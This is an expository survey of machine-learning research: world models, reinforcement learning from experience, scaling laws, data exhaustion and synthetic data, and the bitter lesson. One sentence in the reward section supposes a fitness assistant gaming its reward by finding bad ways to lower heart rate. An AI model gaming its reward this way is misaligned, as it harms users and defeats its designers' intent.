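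V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than 60 times as many hours of video as the four-year-old in LeCun's comparison has been awake, yet it grasped a box in one out of every four attempts. Its supporters can fairly answer that a child has hands and chooses what to look at and touch. But that implies that part of what is missing is action, which is where Sutton and Silver's argument starts.

Newer results are mixed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May gave mathematical support for JEPA's aims but also showed that current models are brittle. Other researchers still build models that generate pixels. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, trained only on recordings of people playing Minecraft, learned to find diamonds in the game by practising inside video it generated.

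LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and he now works on world models at his own company, AMI Labs. Michael Rabbat, one of the lead researchers on V-JEPA 2, is now AMI's vice president for world models. In September 2026 he said that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). AMI and its partners have explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. Ng chose manufacturing as Landing AI's market, so the two approaches may eventually compete for the same factories.

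### Learning from reward

Sutton and Silver start from a different weakness of learning from examples. Somebody has to know the right answer before a network can copy it, and in many situations nobody does. A player who loses a game of chess after 60 moves learns the result, but not which move was the mistake.

Sutton's temporal-difference learning, which he published in 1988, is a way around this. The system keeps an estimate, V(s), of how much reward it can expect from each situation s. After every step it compares that estimate with what happened next and corrects it:

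V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next situation and r is any reward received on the way there. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the step size α sets how large each correction is. The part in square brackets is the surprise, the difference between what the system now expects and what it expected a moment ago.

Suppose a program is learning a board game in which a win is worth 1 and everything else 0, with γ = 1 and α = 0.1. It moves from position A, which it rates at 0.5, to position B, which it rates at 0.7. The move earns no reward, so its estimate for A rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.7 − 0.5) = 0.52. It then wins from B, so its estimate for B rises to 0.7 + 0.1 × (1 + 0 − 0.7) = 0.73. The next time it goes from A to B, its estimate for A rises to 0.52 + 0.1 × (0.73 − 0.52) = 0.541. The win has now raised the estimates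 for both positions, although nobody labelled either as good. Each estimate serves as the label for the one before it, so this too is learning by prediction.

In practice there are too many positions to list, so a neural network estimates their values. In 2017, Silver's team at DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which used such a network to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without any human games. The network takes a position and gives a value for it and a probability for each possible move. A search looks ahead along the most promising moves and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. The program plays whole games against itself this way, and training then adjusts the network to better predict the search's moves and the results of the games. Its value estimates are trained on final results, not with the step-by-step update above. The program starts out playing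 at random and improves because its opponent is always about as good as it is. It went on to beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, winning 155 of 1,000 games and losing 6.

AlphaZero is very good evidence that a machine can outperform people without copying them, but poor evidence of efficient learning. It played about 40 million games against itself, which would take a person playing ten a day some 11,000 years. Its designers also gave it the rules and a search procedure, which are the built-in knowledge that Marcus pointed to. Few jobs can be practised at the speed of a computer and scored without dispute, as chess can.

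### An era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that this kind of learning should now be used outside games. Like Ng, they think that developers are running out of useful human text, and they add that imitating people can't produce knowledge people don't have. In their example, a model trained on the thoughts of people 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by appealing to spirits, and only experiments could correct it.

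Their example of the alternative is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with around 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then produced 100 million more by trial and error, using a proof-checking program to check each attempt.

Silver and Sutton want future systems to learn over months or years in one continuous stream, whereas today's chatbots carry little from one conversation to the next. The systems would act for themselves, by using computers or running laboratory equipment, and would plan with their own world models. Above all, their rewards would come from the consequences of their actions. Developers often train language models on people's judgements of which answer looks better, and Silver and Sutton say this limits the model to what the judges can recognise. In their view, a cookery assistant should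 learn from whether people liked the cake rather than from an expert's opinion of the recipe.

Choosing the reward is difficult. A fitness assistant rewarded only for a lower resting heart rate might find bad ways to lower it. Silver and Sutton propose a second network that combines signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward suited to the user's goal, and that adjusts when the user is unhappy. They only sketch this idea and report no experiments with it. Many consequences also take months to appear, and a real-world system can't make 40 million attempts.

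### Networks that stop learning

A system that learns from a lifelong stream must be able to keep learning, but ordinary networks are bad at this. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, using ImageNet photographs. They trained a network to tell apart one pair of categories, such as cats and houses, then another pair, and so on for thousands of equally difficult tasks. On early tasks the network got up to 88% of test pictures right. By the 2,000th task it did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. This loss of the ability to learn new tasks is different from forgetting, in which a network loses old skills.

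The same thing happened when the team trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk by reinforcement learning. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed at every attempt, even though its task hadn't changed. Most units in its network had gone dormant, giving almost no output whatever the input, so training could no longer change them much.

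The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, is a small change to ordinary training. At each step it resets a tiny share of the least useful units to new random weights. This kept the network learning through all the tasks. An old technique that penalises large weights also worked well on the photographs and largely worked for the robot, but in a third experiment, a network trained with this penalty from the start still lost some of its ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues conclude that the weakness isn't inherent in neural networks. They could not test large language models, since a proper study takes thousands of times more computing than training one network. It is therefore uncertain how much the problem affects the systems people use. Most of these avoid it because their developers freeze the weights before release.

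### What Sutton and Silver are building

Sutton's longer programme is the Alberta Plan, which he wrote in 2022 with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, colleagues at the University of Alberta. Its premise is that the world is always far more complex than the agent, so no agent can learn everything in advance. Under the plan, the agent should have no special training period and should learn and plan at every moment with whatever computing power it has. The plan has twelve steps, and the early ones are modest, starting with continual learning in simple systems whose inputs the designer has chosen.

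The eleventh step is a design called OaK, which Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines. The agent is supposed to invent its own concepts. A household robot might notice that "door open" is a useful feature and make opening the door a goal. It would then learn a skill for doing so, learn what usually follows, and use "open the door" as a single step in its plans. Sutton has acknowledged that much of this can't be done until continual learning is reliable.

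In July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to pursue these ideas. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reported that Sutton calls current methods "weak and inefficient" and says they need fundamentally new ideas rather than more tweaks. The remedy for lost plasticity, however, was arguably a tweak. The lab's stated "holy grail" is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain and a small fraction of what a single graphics chip in a modern data centre uses.

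The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes Oak Lab's first research post, which deals with noise. Ordinary training adjusts all the weights in response to an error. If a system predicts rain from humidity and a stream of random numbers, each wrong forecast also changes the weights on the random numbers, and they never settle. Sutton's method, IDBD, gives every weight its own step size, which grows when corrections to that weight keep pointing the same way and shrinks when they cancel out. The random numbers therefore gradually stop affecting the forecast. Sutton and Javed have extended this method from simple models to neural networks, and in their tests the new version found the real pattern where standard training fit the noise. These are early results on small problems, far below the scale of a trillion weights.

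Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that also focuses on reinforcement learning but seems much less worried about electricity. In June it arranged to use Google's cloud computers with Nvidia's newest chips (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). The venture firm Sequoia, one of its investors, writes in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company uses no human data or pretraining. Silver's best-known successes outside board games did rely on human data. AlphaProof started from human proofs, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, started by imitating human players.

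Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that three of AlphaStar's developers have joined Silver as co-founders of the company. Junhyuk Oh, who will lead reinforcement learning there, worked with Silver at DeepMind on a system that searched for its own learning rule by trying out variations on many agents at once. In 2025 they reported that the rule it found beat hand-designed ones on Atari games. So using a large amount of computing might be a way to find new learning principles.

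### How far this is from Ng's approach

None of these programmes, except possibly Sutton's, saves on data the way Bayesian Program Learning does. V-JEPA 2 used over a million hours of video, and AlphaZero used tens of millions of games. LeCun and Silver would agree with Ng that a good method needs a great deal of experience before its strengths show. But they favour a different kind of experience from much of his practical work. LeCun's approach learns by predicting hidden parts of the video instead of labels, and Sutton and Silver's learns from what happens after an action.

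Learning by prediction and from experience still requires human work. People filtered the YouTube collection, operated the robot arms for 62 hours and photographed the goals. Reinforcement learning often needs people to build practice environments and rewards that can't be cheated. Sutton objects to preparing data in advance at all. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the pair call synthetic data "a big mistake" because any simulator is much simpler than the world.

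Ng's advice makes sense for a factory that has 50 pictures of a defect and can't let a system learn by shipping bad parts. The factory could still benefit from LeCun's work by using an encoder trained on video as its pretrained network. Sutton's ideas would matter more to a factory whose products and lighting keep changing, because a frozen system gets steadily worse there until somebody retrains it.

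### Language models that learn from reward

Supporters of current methods can say that the training of language models already uses most of these ideas. Developers train them on pictures as well as text, and then by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a checker or a test can score each attempt. Silver and Sutton largely agree. They note that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek developed problem-solving strategies when its trainers rewarded correct answers, and they take this as a sign that the transition to learning from experience may have begun.

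This weakens the stronger claims on their side. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, Sutton argued that generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own output, and so can't make real discoveries. Language models have since found new mathematical proofs that computers have checked. The checker supplies the kind of outside signal that Sutton says imitation lacks, but the system that used it began by predicting human text. Silver's decision to do without such text therefore looks like a handicap wherever good text exists. It may make more sense where people's knowledge is limited or wrong.

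The point about continual learning is better supported. A language model can use what it reads during a task, and some products save notes between sessions, but the weights normally stay fixed until the developer trains a new version. It is still unclear whether notes and a long memory are enough for most jobs. Ng's proposed test, which includes days of training for an unfamiliar job, would be a reasonable way to find out.

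LeCun's approach may also become part of the language models he criticises. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder, which had learned without text, to a language model with 8 billion weights. The combined system answered 84% of the questions correctly on a standard test about videos, the best result at the time for a model of that size.

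## How much more data improves performance, and when it runs out

Ng's strategy depends on larger training sets reliably improving performance. Researchers were testing this before deep learning took off, and they can now predict fairly well how much a given amount of extra data will help. They have also measured how quickly the data needed for each further improvement grows, and estimated when language models will use up the text that people have published.

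### From word choice to photographs

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, wanted to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft. They considered designing new learning methods, but first tried giving existing methods much more text. The task was to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". No one had to label the data by hand, because well-edited text already contains the right word. They gathered a billion words, about a thousand times more than anyone had used on this problem, and trained four simple learners on larger and larger portions.

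Banko and Brill found that the accuracy of all four learners, averaged over ten sets of confusable words, was still rising at a billion words of text, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase. Letting three of the learners vote, a common way to raise accuracy, helped with small amounts of text but lowered accuracy with the largest. Banko and Brill concluded that the field should put more effort into building large collections of text and less into comparing methods on small ones. Results of this kind encouraged Raina, Madhavan and Ng to train much larger networks in 2009.

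Choosing between words such as "then" and "than" is a favourable case because ordinary text contains many examples of each. *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* tested the claim on a different problem, estimating how common each word is. For some words, the estimate still hadn't settled after a billion words of text. Language has many rare words, so some remain scarce in any collection.

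In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) turned the idea into a general argument. According to Anderson (2015), in *Creating a Data-Driven Organization*, they argued that simple models with a lot of data beat more elaborate models with less. They worked at Google, which had released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web pages. The pages were full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, but they held a million times as many words as the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of English. The paper was an essay rather than an experiment, and its main examples came from language.

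Image networks grew for five years up to 2017, while the standard training set, ImageNet, stayed at about a million labelled pictures. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, trained a network on 300 million pictures that an algorithm had labelled from signals such as links between web pages. About 20% of the labels were wrong, partly because the algorithm sometimes confused things like tortoises and tortoiseshell glasses.

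The team then trained the network further on ImageNet, where it got 79.2% of test pictures right, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained only on ImageNet, a gain of 1.7 points from 250 times as many pictures. On a test of finding objects in photographs, the score rose from 34.3 to 37.4. Larger networks gained more, with about 3 points for a 152-layer network and 1.9 for a 50-layer one. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of pictures, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount.

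### A formula for the learning curve

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, reported a much broader test from Baidu, nine months after Ng announced that he was leaving. They took training sets for speech recognition, image recognition, translation and language modelling, and trained networks on portions that roughly doubled in size. For each portion they searched for the network size that did best. The experiments used about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips. In every field the results fitted a curve of the same general form:

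error = a × n^(−b) + c

Here n is the number of training examples. The floor, c, is the error that would remain with unlimited data, for instance because some recordings are inaudible or some test labels are wrong. The rest, a × n^(−b), is the reducible error, which follows a power law. The exponent b sets how steeply it falls as n grows, and a sets how high the curve lies.

A team needs 2^(1/b) times as much data to halve the reducible error. That is about 10 times as much when b = 0.3 and about 1,000 times as much when b = 0.1.

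Suppose a speech recogniser trained on 1,000 hours of recordings has an error rate of 10%, of which 2 points are the floor, and the exponent b is 0.3. With 10,000 hours the 8 reducible points fall to 4, so the error rate is 6%. With 100,000 hours it is 4%, and with a million hours it is 3%. The first improvement of 4 points takes 9,000 extra hours, the next 2 points take 90,000, and the next 1 point takes 900,000.

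Hestness and colleagues measured these exponents:

| Task | b | Data needed to halve the reducible error |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a picture | 0.31 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.30 | 10 times |
| Translation, German to English | 0.13 | about 225 times |
| Predicting the next character of a text | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word of a text | 0.066 | about 39,000 times |

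The last two rows measure error by the loss, which grows as the model gives lower probabilities to the text that actually follows. Halving a loss is a much bigger improvement than it sounds, so these rows aren't directly comparable with the others. Still, all the exponents are well below the 0.5 or 1 that learning theory usually predicts, including the theory behind Ng's argument for clean labels. Deep Speech 2's errors fell 40% with each tenfold increase in data, which corresponds to b = 0.22.

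The formula supports Ng's strategy because it makes the returns from more data predictable. A company can train on 1%, 2% and 4% of its data, fit the curve and estimate the cost of reaching a performance target before paying for more recordings. Hestness and colleagues wrote that better network designs often depend on "unreliable epiphany", and presented larger training sets and more computing as a lower-risk complement.

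They also found that better designs lowered the curve without making it steeper, reducing a in the formula but not changing b. Two quite different types of word-prediction network had almost exactly the same exponent, and changing the training method for character prediction cut the loss by about 5% at every dataset size.

Ng's critics can point to the same formula, since each halving of the error in speech recognition takes ten times as much data. A better learning principle might show up as a larger b. Hestness and colleagues had found nothing that changed b, but they thought the potential gains from doing so were immense, especially for language. A smaller a would also help, and it would save the most data in fields where error falls most slowly as data grows. If a new design removes 20% of the reducible error, matching that improvement with data alone would take about twice as much data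 when b is 0.3, and about nine times as much when b is 0.1.

With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, the networks Hestness and colleagues trained on ImageNet did no better than guessing, so the formula is little help in predicting results for a factory with 50 pictures of a defect. None of their real tasks had reached the error floor, c, even with the largest datasets, so these experiments could not show how high it was.

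### Balancing text and network size

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, did the same for language models on a much larger scale in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for.

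"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" measured the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. When only the amount of text, n, limited the model, the loss fell in proportion to n^(−0.095), so ten times as much text cut it by about 20%. In one of the paper's examples, the loss falls from 3.4 to 2.8. The typical probability the model gives to the right token then rises from about 3% to 6%, which is more useful than a 20% cut suggests.

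Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that, given ten times as much computing, developers should make the network 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much training text. Most followed this advice, and for two years they built ever larger networks while training most of them on around 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was wrong. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with two reducible parts:

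loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimates a language model's loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β. E is the lowest loss any model could reach, because even a perfect model couldn't predict every word people write. N is the number of weights, and A/N^α is the loss due to the network being too small. D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^β is the loss due to too little training. If a team increases only N or only D, the other term soon accounts for most of the loss that can still be reduced. The paper found that a team should increase both in equal proportion.

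DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computing as its earlier model, Gopher, but with 70 billion weights instead of 280 billion, and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a wide-ranging set of exam questions, more than 7 points above Gopher, and needed much less computing to run.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced the earlier mistake partly to the training schedule. Engineers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one fixed schedule for every network, so results taken partway through a run were worse than if they had planned the run to stop there. This skewed their estimate of how much text a model needs. Most of their networks were also very small. Their advice was wrong for two years even though the curves were smooth and the predictions precise, which is a reason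 to be careful when extrapolating from such curves.

Ng compares deep learning to a rocket, with the model as the engine and data as the fuel. The Chinchilla results suggest a ratio of fuel to engine of about 20 training tokens for each weight, while GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers now train small models on far more text, because a small model costs less each time someone uses it.

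Both sets of laws assume that every token is new. That assumption has become doubtful, and several groups have been revising the formulas. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) treats the number of unique tokens and the number of passes through them as separate quantities, and studies the lowest loss a developer can reach with a fixed collection of text and unlimited computing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests thinking in terms of effective information instead of raw tokens, because two collections of the same length can differ in how repetitive, difficult and relevant to the intended tasks they are. Training on a text again helps a model memorise rare facts, but it adds less than training on a new one.

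### Choosing examples instead of collecting them

Under a power law, error falls slowly as data grows because most new examples repeat what the network has already learned. If a network can already tell cats from dogs in ordinary poses, another photo of a cat in an ordinary pose improves it very little. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) noted in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that going from 3% to 2% error may take ten times as many random examples, and hoped that a few well-chosen ones might be enough.

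"Beyond neural scaling laws" first analyses a very simple learner that has to find the boundary between two groups of points. A random point usually lies far from the boundary, where the learner already classifies it correctly. A point close to the boundary narrows down the boundary's possible position. If the learner keeps only such points, and discards a larger share as the original dataset grows, each example it keeps still adds information. The error then falls exponentially with the number of examples kept, much faster than a power law.

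This requires knowing which examples are close to the boundary. In practice, a researcher first trains a rough model and ranks examples by how difficult they are for that model. If the rough model's boundary is tilted 10 degrees from the true one, discarding more than about three-quarters of a very large collection brings no further gain, and the curve turns back into a power law. It is best to keep the hard examples when data is plentiful but the easy ones when it is scarce, because a learner with little data hasn't yet learned the basics.

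Sorscher and colleagues then tried discarding data from real image sets. Their ranking method grouped ImageNet pictures with K-means, the technique that Coates, Lee and Ng had used in 2011, and treated pictures far from the centre of any group as hard. With it, they could discard 20% of ImageNet without losing accuracy. When they started from a network pretrained on a larger set, training on a tenth of CIFAR-10 matched or beat training on all of it. However, most existing ranking methods worked poorly on ImageNet.

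*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score examples one by one break down when they keep 30% or less of the data, where large gains were expected. Most of them then do worse than random selection because the examples they keep no longer resemble the full dataset. Even with better ranking, selection reduces only computing and perhaps labelling, since someone still has to collect the large dataset before choosing from it.

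Web text contains more rubbish than ImageNet, so filtering it should help more. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised by the research group Epoch AI in 2024) collects the evidence. One team filtered and deduplicated Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages, and got 5 trillion tokens that trained better models than hand-picked collections did. Another team filtered its web text to a fifth of the original size, then got better results from the best half of the filtered text than from all of it.

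The gains were modest, though. In the second case they were smaller than the gain from tripling the amount of text, and a third team's selection method was worth only about 20% more text. Villalobos and colleagues therefore didn't find selection very promising as a way to make up for a shortage of text. Selection may still be one of the cheaper improvements left for a developer who can't get three times as much text.

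### When public text runs out

The forecast has moved several times. According to Fortune (2024), the original study predicted that high-quality text would run out in 2026, and the revision gave a range of two to eight years. Villalobos and colleagues' central estimate is now 2028, and they think exhaustion is very likely by 2032.

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* puts the supply of training text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It estimates that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text on each and 4 bytes to a token. These figures give roughly 440 trillion tokens, and the paper's central estimate, which allows for uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion. The paper judges that developers could use between 10% and 40% of this without hurting their models, and that training on the text several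 times could be worth up to five times as much as training on it once. Using 20% and tripling its value through repetition, for example, gives about 300 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and they had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 58 trillion in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 330 trillion in 2028. Growth is so fast that even if the supply of text were twice as large as estimated, it would last less than a year longer. If developers trained their models on far more than 20 tokens per weight, the text would run out about a year sooner. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, was already trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per weight.

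Villalobos and colleagues also considered other sources of data. Private messages and posts on closed platforms would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but using them would gravely violate privacy, and much of the writing is poor. Pictures and video wouldn't add enough. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words in a year, but their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

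OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes Elon Musk's claim that AI has "exhausted" all human training data and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's remark about "peak data", noting that nearly all models have been trained on the public web. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because companies such as OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their largest training sets. Ng wrote in a December 2025 letter that developers had used nearly all the open text, which puts him closer to Musk and Sutskever on the public web.

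The shortage is worse in some languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up just 1.3% of the world's web content, and that Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028.

### Text that models write

Language models can produce almost any amount of text. OpenAI's were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year. But a model trained on model-written text may learn the mistakes in that text and lose the variety of human writing, and these problems may get worse with each generation of models.

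An early study by Banko and Brill found that adding automatically labelled text improved accuracy only up to a point. They had ten classifiers choose "among" or "between" in new text, and kept only the cases where all ten agreed. Training on a million correctly labelled words gave 81.8% accuracy. Adding 10 million words labelled by the classifiers raised it to 83.4%, but adding 500 million lowered it to 82.5%. A billion correctly labelled words gave 90.2%. When they also kept the cases where the classifiers disagreed, accuracy with 500 million words fell to 53.2%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

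Developers now mostly avoid the problem by keeping the model close to human text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two approaches. A model can rewrite existing web pages, either as clear, encyclopedia-style prose or as questions and answers, or it can write its own textbook-style passages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared them and found that writing from scratch did worse than every kind of rewriting. The same study cites an experiment with more than 1,000 language models, in which a mixture with about 30% synthetic text sped up training considerably. Using models with more than 8 billion weights to write the text gave no better results.

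This makes sense if the facts come mainly from the human page and the rewriting model only presents them more clearly. In that case, rewriting makes human text more useful for training but doesn't replace it. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tries to extend this gain by training the rewriting model, rewarding it for text that improves the model trained on that text. It reports that performance keeps improving with a fixed collection, while longer training on the original text stops helping.

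*BeyondWeb* (2025) notes that OpenAI highlighted synthetic data as a key innovation in GPT-5, but that researchers don't fully understand when and how it works. Its experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones. So there is good public evidence that rewritten text helps small models, but weaker evidence about how much it helps large ones.

Model-written data is more reliable where a program can check it, though most writing has no such checker. A proof checker or a software test can throw away wrong answers, as AlphaProof's proof checker did, so errors don't build up the way Banko and Brill saw.

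### Tasks that experts write, and places to practise

Developers also pay people to produce data that the web lacks. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (Z Finance, 2026), an article on China's data industry, reports that one record of a real user's actions can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, or a few hundred dollars, so 10,000 of them would cost 10 to 30 million yuan. A record of a complicated piece of office work across several programs can cost about 10,000 yuan. Buyers pay these prices because the data is used in the last stage of training, where a model copies experts' examples or practises for a score in a simulated environment, and the improvement shows quickly.

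Results depend heavily on the quality of the work. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) describes a successful case in which the data company Snorkel AI and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center built a model to find patients with a particular type of cancer. Specialists wrote eight rules for labelling medical records and refined them against 3,200 records that they had labelled by hand. The model classified 93% of cases correctly. The method resembles Ng's approach, since the experts spent their time agreeing on rules instead of labelling every record.

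Z Finance describes a Chinese data order worth 5 million yuan that passed through so many subcontractors that the people at the end earned 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. They did the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest. Some suppliers also sell sets of questions that closely resemble public benchmarks, which raise a model's score without improving the model much. In response, large buyers test whether each supplier's data improves the model, and permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't. This is Ng's data-centric method on a large scale, since the buyers keep the model fixed and test the data.

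Less public evidence exists about practice environments, because companies rarely publish how much each one improves performance. These environments should work best where a program can score the result. Each one mainly teaches a narrow set of tasks, as Ng noted, so a firm that wants a model to handle insurance claims may first have to build a simulated claims office.

Villalobos and colleagues expect that models will eventually have to learn from real-world experiments to surpass human knowledge of the world. Silver and Sutton make a similar argument, but the two groups differ on how soon this will matter. Villalobos and colleagues think that synthetic data, data from other fields and more efficient training will probably overcome the shortage of public text.

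## How much of the progress came from new ideas

A learning curve measures how performance changes with more data or computing power while the method stays the same. But researchers changed their methods and enlarged their networks at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton made the best-known argument on this question in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He thinks 70 years of AI research show that general methods that use more computing power beat methods that rely on people's knowledge of the problem. In his account, computing gets exponentially cheaper, but a research project lasts only a few years, so researchers treat computing power as fixed and improve their systems by building in what they know. This helps at first, but the gains level off, and the added knowledge often makes the system harder to run at a larger scale.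 Eventually a general method overtakes it. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that keep improving with more computing power.

He gives four cases. In chess, most researchers had tried to encode how strong players understand a position. IBM's Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of moves instead, and many researchers dismissed it as brute force when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract in a 1970s competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In vision, researchers once looked for edges or simple solid shapes, and neural networks replaced most of that work.

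Chess supports Sutton's argument less clearly than he suggests, because Deep Blue scored positions using about 8,000 features, many of which its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. Sutton also chose cases in which the general method won and left out general methods that got more computing and still disappointed, such as the 11.2-billion-weight network that Ng's group trained in 2013.

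A common reply is that convolution and the transformer are human designs too. Sutton accepts that modern vision networks still use convolution. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. Most language models before it were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read one token at a time and store what they have read in a fixed-size memory. Information from the third token can reach the 500th only if it survives the updates in between, and a chip has to finish one token before it starts the next. For each token, a transformer scores how relevant every earlier token is and takes a weighted average of their encodings. It can therefore use earlier tokens directly, and chips can process all the tokens of a training text at once.

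This design fits Sutton's lesson because it contains hardly any knowledge about language and works for images too, but it was still a new idea that somebody had to invent. Sutton's essay is a good argument against building in facts about a subject, but a much weaker one against looking for better ways to learn, which he has spent his career doing.

### AlexNet

AlexNet, an image recognition network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, set off the deep learning boom by winning the 2012 ImageNet competition. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven versions of the network. Its top five guesses missed the correct category for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

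Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton needed a large labelled dataset, fast chips and new training techniques. Their dataset had 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and they trained a network of 60 million weights on two graphics cards in five to six days. They also reported how much several of their design choices reduced errors. The table gives the extra mistakes per hundred pictures without each choice, when the network has only one guess per picture.

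| Change to AlexNet | Extra mistakes per 100 pictures |
|---|---|
| Remove any one of the middle layers | about 2 |
| Halve the number of filters, to fit on one chip | 1.7 |
| Remove the step that balances the activity of neighbouring units | 1.4 |
| Train without altering the colours of the pictures | more than 1 |
| Summarise separate regions of the picture instead of overlapping ones | 0.4 |

On an earlier set of test pictures, AlexNet's first guess was wrong 37.5% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the best earlier system, so no single change in the table explains the lead. The table gives no figures for the techniques that mattered most. Without shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, the network memorised its training set, and the researchers would have had to use a much smaller one. It also memorised the training set without dropout, which switches off a random half of the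 units in some layers at each step so that they can't depend on each other. A smaller test network learned six times as fast with units that turn negative sums into zero as it did with older units, and the researchers thought that experiments on networks as large as AlexNet would have been impractical without the newer units.

The AlexNet paper has no experiment with a smaller dataset, so it doesn't show how much the million labels contributed. But much of the design was old. LeCun had trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits in 1989, and a network of AlexNet's size would have been far too slow to train on the computers of that time. Better training techniques can also improve a network without making it larger. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2022 the researcher Andrej Karpathy updated the training of LeCun's 1989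 network, kept it the same size, and cut its errors by 60%. It also cites a finding that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less computing.

### From labels to prediction

Labels then became the obstacle. Google tried automatic labels in 2017, but they brought only a small gain. A network that learns by predicting the next word doesn't need labels.

Predicting the next word was not new either. Bengio and his colleagues had trained a neural network to do it in 2003, on about 14 million words of news. In 2018, Alec Radford, Karthik Narasimhan, Tim Salimans and Sutskever, who had moved to OpenAI, showed that the same training could prepare a network for many other tasks. They trained a transformer with 117 million weights to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it a little more on labelled examples of each task, such as answering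 questions about a passage. It beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks.

They also tested which parts of the method mattered. The full system's average score across the tasks was 74.7. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered the score to 69.1, while keeping the transformer but removing pretraining lowered it to 59.9. At that size, changing how the network learned raised the score more than twice as much as changing its design.

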